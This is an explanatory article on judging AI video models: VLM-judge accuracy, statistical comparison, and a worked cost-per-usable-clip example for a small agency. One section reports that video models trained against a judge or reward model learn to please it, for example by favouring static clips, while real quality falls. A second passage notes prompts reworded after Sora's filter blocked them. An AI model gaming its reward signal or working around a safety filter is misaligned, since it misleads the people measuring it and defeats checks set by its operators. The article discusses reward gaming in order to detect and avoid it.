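In Gemini's scores, physics is the weakest area for five of the six models, and colour is among the strongest for all of them. The exception is Wan 2.1 1.3B, which scores slightly lower on human bodies than on physics. Claude's scores also put physics low and colour high, so the pattern isn't specific to Gemini. But on the prompts that both judged, colour beat physical mechanics by 1.9 points in Gemini's scores and by only 1.0 in Claude's. Claude was also stricter overall, giving Veo an average of 3.25 where Gemini gave it 4.28 for the same clips. A score of 4.28 out of 5 from a VLM therefore doesn't mean that a clip is nearly perfect, and is useful only for comparison with other scores from the same judge.

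The last column shows why it is risky to choose a model by a single criterion. With six models, a correlation below about 0.89 could be due to chance, and most of the criteria have correlations below that. On composition, the two judges' rankings were unrelated. No one checked the scores for individual criteria against human judgments, because the human raters in this study gave only one overall vote per pair.

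### One task, four judges

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of VLM judge matters. The benchmark gives a video model a starting picture and one of 27 tasks, such as driving a toy car through a maze, untying a knot or packing a beach bag with the items that belong in it. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100.

The judge scores the video separately on completeness and on following the rules. For completeness, it watches at two frames per second and gives 1 if the video finished the task, 0.5 if it partly finished and 0 if it failed. For the rules, it watches at four frames per second in windows of ten frames and flags suspicious moments, which software then shows it again at eight frames per second. The score for each rule is 1 / (x + 1), where x is the number of violations, so a car that drives through one wall gets a half on that rule and a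 car that drives through three gets a quarter. The final score is the completeness score multiplied by the average rule score.

To test the judge, four annotators ranked sets of three videos, with two annotators per set. He and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and dropped the pairs on which the two annotators contradicted each other, as well as some that formed cycles, which left more than 1,100. The table shows how often each version of the judge picked the same video as the annotators. It also gives the AUC, a related measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

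| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full method | 73.2% | 0.803 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no second look at flagged moments | 69.5% | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no short windows | 68.3% | 0.753 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.3% | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 59.1% | 0.624 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 0.478 |

Given the same instructions and videos, four VLMs ranged from useful to no better than chance. A report that "a VLM judged the clips" therefore means little unless it names the VLM and gives its accuracy on that kind of clip. The ranking probably doesn't transfer to other tasks, since He and colleagues may have refined their instructions with Gemini in mind. They also compared only models in a similar, fairly low price range, so stronger models might do better.

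Even 73.2% overstates accuracy, because the filtering removed the pairs that people found hardest to judge. Accuracy was lowest where success depends on small physical details or on how things connect. It was 69% on tasks tagged as physics and 70% on topology tasks, such as the knot, compared with 80% on tasks that depend on how an object can be used.

On the narrower question of whether a clip shows the requested action, Zhu and colleagues found that current VLMs agreed with people on almost nine clips in ten. An older, lower figure is still cited as proof that VLMs can't replace human raters. In 2024, *GenAI Arena* found that GPT-4o, the best model it tested, matched human votes only 49.19% of the time, averaged over image generation, image editing and video. That result is out of date, since GPT-4o is several generations old. It was also better than random guessing, because voters could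 declare a tie as well as pick a winner.

### Better questions can matter more than a better model

Asking a VLM to "rate the story from 1 to 5" doesn't specify what makes a story good. For videos with several shots and sound, Wei and colleagues replaced that instruction with multiple-choice questions written in advance for each prompt. The rank correlation with expert ratings of story coherence rose from 0.60 to 0.85. With the same questions, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, reached 0.82, far above the newer model's 0.60 without them.

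Questions alone may not be enough to judge layout, such as whether the waiter stands to the left of the customer. Wei and colleagues let the VLM call other programs, including object detectors and pose estimators, and base its judgment on their output. Its correlation with experts rose from 0.41 to 0.79 for layout within a shot and from 0.43 to 0.77 for layout across shots. These gains came from the tools, so they are not evidence that rubrics on their own improve the VLM's judgment.

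A cheaper improvement is to calculate the score from the VLM's probabilities instead of using its single answer. A VLM assigns a probability to every possible next word or number, then chooses one. Suppose it gives 60% to "3" and 40% to "4". One request may return 3 and the next may return 4. *MSBench* takes the average weighted by the probabilities, which is 3.4 every time. This also separates clips that would otherwise tie on 3.

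### Right about models, wrong about clips

*MSBench* tested how much its results depended on its judge, Qwen3.8-27B, by scoring all the videos again with Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, a VLM from a different company. The two rankings of the 14 video systems had a correlation of 0.996, and only Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, which had been 0.04 points apart, swapped places.

That figure understates the judge's importance. Under *MSBench*'s weights, only about 35% of a system's final score comes from the four measures that Doubao rescored. Specialised programs and the number of usable shots determine most of the rest, and those didn't change. The rank correlations between the two judges on the four rescored measures are more informative.

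| Measure | Single videos | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Content the script asked for | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Consistency of backgrounds | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of people and objects | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.26 | 0.82 |

On physics, the two judges hardly agree about single videos, but they rank the systems in much the same way. Qwen's ratings of physical plausibility also correlated more strongly with human ratings for systems (0.66) than for single videos (0.31).

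Averaging explains most of this, as it does for human voters who disagree. Suppose model A's clips are 0.2 points better than model B's on average, but the measured gap on any one prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, because clips vary and the judge makes mistakes. On a single prompt, the judge will prefer A's clip about 58% of the time. The average gap over 50 prompts has a standard deviation of 1 / √50 = 0.14, so A scores higher 92% of the time. With 200 prompts, A is almost certain to score higher.

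When Inbasekar and colleagues had Gemini score the same clips twice, its two scores for the same clip and criterion differed by 0.44 points on average. That is almost as large as the 0.5-point gap between the best and worst video models' averages. Yet no video model's overall average changed by more than about 0.05 points between the runs.

Averaging cancels only errors that vary from clip to clip. If a judge gives every clip from model B 0.3 points too much because B's pictures are sharper, B will seem better than an equally good model A, and more prompts will make the wrong answer look more certain. The confidence interval doesn't include this kind of error, so a small gap in VLM scores is weaker evidence than the interval makes it appear.

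High agreement with human raters on how systems rank is also easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. Almost any sensible score can tell a leading commercial model from one that omits half the script. *MSBench* checked its nine leading systems alone, and its ranking still had a correlation of 0.87 with human preferences. That is a stronger result than the match on WorldJen's six models.

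The evidence is less encouraging for choosing the better of two clips. *MSBench*'s final score, which combines the VLM with specialised programs, matched people's preference in 67.1% of cases, while one annotator's choice predicted another's in 77.0%. Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights for their judge's 16 scores to the votes on 30 prompts, then correctly predicted 62.6% of the votes on the other 20.

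WorldJen's judge predicted 62.6% of human votes, less than half of the way from guessing (50%) to the limit of about 79%. Any two raters agreed only 66.9% of the time, which fits a vote in which about 79% of people side with the majority on each pair of videos. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore predict about 79% of votes.

The fitted weights relate the judge's scores to the raters' votes. Prompt following has the largest weight (0.26), followed by composition (0.13), while human bodies and object permanence have zero weight. The instructions told raters to choose by faithfulness to the prompt and not by visual polish, so the weights partly reflect those instructions. They don't show that viewers are indifferent to deformed hands.

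### When a model trains to please the judge

Developers also use judges during training. They can have a video model generate several clips per prompt, score the clips with a reward model, and adjust the video model to produce more like the highest-scoring ones. Inbasekar and colleagues suggest a milder use, having a judge choose between several saved versions of a model. In both cases developers use the score to shape the model as well as measure it, so the final model reflects whatever raises the score.

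Suppose a video model makes two kinds of waiter clip equally often. In the calm kind, the waiter barely moves, and the judge gives it 4.5 where viewers would give it 3.5. In the lively kind, he pours while the camera circles the table, and both the judge and the viewers give it 4.2. The judge's average is 4.35 and the viewers' is 3.85. If training raises the share of calm clips to 90%, the judge's average rises to 4.47 while the viewers' drops to 3.57, and the judge's scores alone would not reveal the drop.

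Real judges have gaps like this. A model trained on WorldJen's physics score would get no reward for keeping the coffee in the cup after the first two seconds. A reward model trained on human votes can learn to favor calm clips, since Allen and colleagues found that raters tended to mark down clips with a lot of motion.

*DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on training video models with human preferences, found this bias in the usual method. Annotators compare two clips made from different random starting points and tend to choose the one with less motion because it has fewer visible faults. The model then learns to generate less motion. *DenseDPO* instead makes both clips from partly scrambled copies of the same real video, so that they move alike and differ only in detail, and has annotators choose the better clip one short segment at a time. Trained on a third of the labelled data, its model produced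 much better motion than one trained in the usual way and matched it on visual quality, consistency and prompt alignment.

*VGI-Bench* (He et al.) measures a related problem in a version of Wan 2.2 that other researchers had trained further on a million synthetic examples. The judge had no part in that training, so the model can't have learned to exploit it. The model's overall score almost doubled after the training, from 21.6 to 40.2. On tasks that depend on the order and timing of events, however, its score for following the rules rose from 58.2 to 68.6 while its score for completing the task fell from 48.1 to 42.4, a decline that someone looking only at the rule score would have missed.

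The combined score for those tasks fell slightly, from 30.2 to 29.0, because He and colleagues multiply the two marks. They chose multiplication to keep still videos from scoring well. A video in which a toy car never leaves its starting square breaks hardly any rules, but it completes none of the task, so it scores zero.

Developers can also keep a second judge out of training and check whether its scores rise too. This works only if the two judges have different weaknesses. Claude and Gemini received identical frames in the WorldJen test, so both would miss any fault that appeared only between those frames.

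## How would a small team compare two models for its own use?

In late 2025 two American newsrooms, The Markup and CalMatters, ran a test of about the size a small team can manage. To find out whether AI video threatened dancers' jobs, they wrote nine prompts, each for a different dance, and gave every prompt once to Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. The dances included the Macarena, the chicken dance and the bird dance of the Cahuilla people of California.

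The Markup published the results of its dance video tests in *Our video tests prove generative AI still sucks at dancing* (2026) and the method in *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos*. One reviewer, with a second to help, answered six pass-or-fail questions about each of the 36 clips. Two were about the dancing: whether the person danced at all, and whether it was the requested dance. The other four were about whether the person's appearance stayed the same, whether the body moved as a human body can, and whether the setting and the camera matched the prompt. Dancers who knew the traditional dances checked the clips of them.

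Thirty-five of the clips showed someone dancing, but no clip showed the requested dance. Eleven clips had flaws in motion or appearance, such as limbs that melted and re-formed. A choreographer called Veo's clip of an exercise from the Horton technique "staggeringly lifelike", although it showed the wrong movement.

### What 36 clips can show

The fault rate is 11 / 36, or 31%. The usual 95% interval for a share gives 16% to 46%, but it is unreliable for small samples. Wilson's formula is better, with z = 1.96:

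(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It gives 18% to 47%. The true rate could therefore be one clip in five or nearly one in two.

None of the 36 clips showed the requested dance, and the usual formula is useless because it gives an interval of zero width when the share is zero. Instead, one can find the true success rate p at which 36 misses in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁶ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 8%, so the four models together probably succeed less than 8% of the time on prompts like these. Each model made only nine clips, though, and the same calculation for one model gives an upper limit of about 28%.

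These limits assume 36 independent clips, but the test had nine prompts with four clips each. A dance that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between clips from the same prompt, the 36 clips are equivalent to 36 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 19 independent ones. The fault rate could then be from about 15% to 53%, and the upper limit on success rises from 8% to about 15%.

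The newsrooms got a fairly good answer to their question about dancers' jobs, at least for the models of late 2025. The result would not have helped anyone choose between the four models, since they all scored zero on the most important question. The prompts weren't neutral either, because the newsrooms had ChatGPT adapt them all to OpenAI's prompting guide for Sora 2, then changed three of them further for Sora after its filter blocked them.

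Newer models can follow choreography much better if the prompt lists the steps. DoNews's *想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (November 2026), a test on a Chinese news site, asked four models for a dance-off with nine moves in order. Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 performed more or less all of them, and Kling 4.0 left out one.

### Before generating anything

A hypothetical agency with three staff makes ten-second clips for cafés to post on social media. It is choosing between model A, at $0.70 a clip, and model B, at $1.05. Its results are also invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real agency.

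The agency should first write down a requirement that a clip can fail: "one drink, made or served by one person, that a client would accept without repairs". It then takes its prompts from its last 60 briefs, keeping the same mix of requests. If a fifth of the briefs asked for a close-up of milk going into coffee, a fifth of the prompts should too. Staff can practise on ten older briefs, spending the same time on each model learning how to word a prompt, and then discard the practice clips.

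The number of votes depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. Suppose people truly prefer B in a share p of pairs. The number of independent votes needed to tell p from an even split is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate, so two equally good models appear different only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real preference of size p four times out of five. For p = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39, and (1.39 / 0.1)² is about 194.

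| True preference for B | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |

Halving a preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the votes needed to confirm it. The 12-point lead of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on Arena's image-to-video board in December amounts to a preference of 51.7%, which would take about 6,600 votes to confirm. That is too many for a small team to check the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

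Three people voting on 60 prompts cast 180 votes. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to 180 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 112 independent votes, enough to detect a preference of about 63%. At that correlation, the team would need at least 58 prompts to detect a 60% preference, no matter how many people voted.

The settings (length, resolution, sound, prompt rewriting) have to match as closely as the services allow. In 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), the testers gave both models the same long prompts and reference material, but they used Seedance through a ByteDance agent that offered 720p and H3 through a different service with different output. They warned readers not to attribute all the difference in sharpness to the models.

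### One clip each, and no names

The agency generates one clip per prompt from each model, 120 in all, for $105. It keeps every clip, including the broken ones, and records the date and any refusals. Nobody reruns a prompt to replace a clip that looks bad.

A script then renames each clip with a random number and randomly picks which clip in each pair plays first. A watermark, a slightly different aspect ratio or louder sound can also identify a model after a few pairs, so the agency crops and adjusts the clips to match. Anyone who has watched the clips with the models' names attached shouldn't vote.

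The three voters work separately, each time choosing the video they would rather send to the client. The 180 votes take an hour of watching in total. The agency counts them only at the end. If it checked five times along the way and stopped as soon as one model had a statistically significant lead, the chance of finding a difference where none exists would rise from 5% to about 14%.

With two models there is no need for Bradley-Terry, because the share of votes is the whole result. Suppose it comes out like this:

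| Votes for B, out of 3 | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 |

B has 66 + 28 + 10 = 104 of the 180 votes, or 57.8%. If the votes were independent, the interval would run from 50.6% to 65.0%, and the agency could announce a narrow win for B.

Resampling by prompt gives a more honest interval. It needs only a spreadsheet with one row per prompt:

1. Draw 60 rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts appear twice or more and others not at all.
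2. Add up B's votes in those rows and divide by 180.
3. Do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

A small example shows why the result varies so much. Suppose B got 3, 0, 2, 3 and 1 votes on five prompts, for 9 of 15, or 60%. One draw might include the first prompt twice and leave out the third, for 3 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 10 votes, or 67%. Another might include the second and fifth prompts twice each and the third once, for 4 votes, or 27%.

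For the agency's 60 prompts, the interval is about 48% to 68%. It includes 50%, so the votes favour B, but not conclusively. Voters agreed on each prompt more than the agency had assumed, so its 180 votes gave only about as much information as 94 independent votes.

### Why the clips failed

After the voting, the same three people look at the clips one at a time, still without model names, and say whether they would send each one to a client. A clip counts as usable if at least two say yes. For each rejected clip, they agree on the main fault and note the second when it appears. A VLM judge could first remove clips with no cup in them, provided it screens both models' clips in the same way.

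| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | 18 | 36 |
| Rejected for aesthetic quality | 2 | 9 |
| Rejected for physical plausibility | 15 | 6 |
| Rejected for temporal consistency | 14 | 4 |
| Rejected for prompt alignment | 11 | 5 |

This explains the close vote. A's clips look better, and voters often chose the prettier of two clips even when neither was fit to send. B's clips are plainer but are coherent, and twice as many are usable. The intervals for the usable share, about 20% to 43% for A and 47% to 71% for B, don't overlap.

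The counts for single criteria are small, so a gap like 11 against 5 could easily be luck. The agency can still use them to decide what to do next. If most of A's consistency faults appear after the seventh second, it could generate six-second clips instead. Shorter clips won't fix faults that are there from the start, such as coffee missing the cup.

The H3 and Seedance test ended without a winner for a similar reason. When asked for a fox in a museum at midnight, H3 kept the room stable but ignored most of the camera instructions, while Seedance followed them but its room became incoherent. A single vote between those clips would mostly have reflected whether the voter cared more about prompt alignment or consistency. Both models failed the last shared task, generating footage from several cameras for training robots, so neither was usable for that job, whichever one people preferred.

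### Cost per usable clip

A model that succeeds with probability s on each attempt needs 1 / s attempts on average. The cost of a clip that the agency can use is therefore

cost per usable clip = price per clip / share of clips accepted.

Someone also has to watch every clip, good or bad. At two minutes a clip and $30 an hour, reviewing adds $1 to the cost of each one.

| | Price per clip | Share accepted | Cost per usable clip | With staff time |
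|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.70 | 30% | $2.33 | $5.67 |
| Model B | $1.05 | 60% | $1.75 | $3.42 |

Model B costs more per clip than A but less per accepted clip. On price alone, this holds as long as A's acceptance rate is below two-thirds of B's (0.70 / 1.05). The measured ratio is one half, but with 60 clips from each model, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.78, so A might still be cheaper. When staff time is included, B is cheaper at any ratio below 0.83 (1.70 / 2.05), and the whole plausible range is below that. The agency should choose B, mainly because it wastes less staff time.

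Real price gaps can be much wider than in this example. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) gives the list price of MAGI-2, released on 25 November, as 0.5 yuan per second at 1080p, about a tenth of Seedance 2.5's. A ten-second clip would cost 5 yuan with MAGI-2 and roughly 50 with Seedance. On price alone, Seedance would have to succeed more than ten times as often to be worth using. Adding 10 yuan of staff time per clip lowers that to four times (60 / 15). Even that looks unlikely, since the same article reports that MAGI-2 ranks above Seedance 2.5 on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking. MAGI-2 is probably the better choice here, unless the agency's own jobs are ones it can't do.

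Retries take up a lot of working time. 雷峰网's *实测可灵4.0* (2026) cites the founder of a studio making AI short dramas, who said the studio needed an average of five generations to get one satisfactory shot. About half of its team of roughly ten spent their time generating and regenerating. At that rate, 20% of generations are accepted, and each usable shot costs five times the list price of one generation, before wages.

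Edits also cost money. When 雷峰网 had Kling 4.0 change the colour of a dancer's suit in an existing clip, the edit worked but used almost as many credits as a new clip. A clip that needs one edit should therefore count as nearly two clips when comparing costs.

### Counting the retries

The DoNews test aimed to measure what matters to a paying user, which is how reliably a model delivers a usable clip once failed attempts are counted. It compared Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 on seven tasks. DoNews complained that a handful of test clips had already cost 100 yuan. Seedance did best on four tasks: a fight, an acting scene, a dance-off and a flame moving past a face. Wan was best at reproducing objects from reference pictures, and Kling was best at showing a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls that knock into one another.

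Winning four tasks out of seven is weak evidence that a model is the best of the four. If all four were equally good and luck picked the winner of each task, one of them would still win four or more tasks about 28% of the time. One good clip per task is also little evidence of how often a model succeeds.

To measure reliability, a tester would set a limit of, say, five attempts per task and log every attempt. Suppose a model needs 1, 2, 1, 4, 1 and 3 attempts on six tasks and fails all five on a seventh, a woman winding spaghetti onto a fork, which none of the four models managed properly. That makes 17 clips for six usable ones, so each usable clip costs 2.8 times the list price. Leaving out the seventh task would reduce this to 12 clips and twice the list price, making the model look better even though it failed that task completely.

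Some tasks fail no matter how many times you retry them. 雷峰网 asked Kling 4.0 for a dancer who beats drums with the ends of her long sleeves, and reworked the request seven or eight times. In the results, she used her hands or turned slowly on the spot, and in some versions the drums moved toward her.

The formula for cost per usable clip assumes that every attempt has the same chance of producing a usable clip. To check this, the agency should rerun the 42 prompts that A failed, once each, in a separate round that doesn't count towards the comparison. If bad luck caused the failures, about 13 of the new clips should be usable. If only two are, model A can't handle most of those jobs, and the agency should send them to B or have someone film them.

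A small team may also want to use two models for one job. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, suggests drafting on the cheaper Kling 4.0 Flash and moving to a larger, more expensive model once the idea works. This saves money when the early failures come from a badly worded prompt, but saves little when they come from an unlucky seed, because the larger model starts from its own noise.

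The agency's result will soon be out of date. OpenAI shut down Sora within months of The Markup's test, and DoNews reported in November that it might bring the model back. To test a new model, the agency needs its 60 prompts, its written definition of a usable clip, 60 clips from the new model and another hour of voting. It could reuse B's old clips, but voters may recognise them. Generating B's clips again costs $63 and also shows whether the model sold as B has changed.
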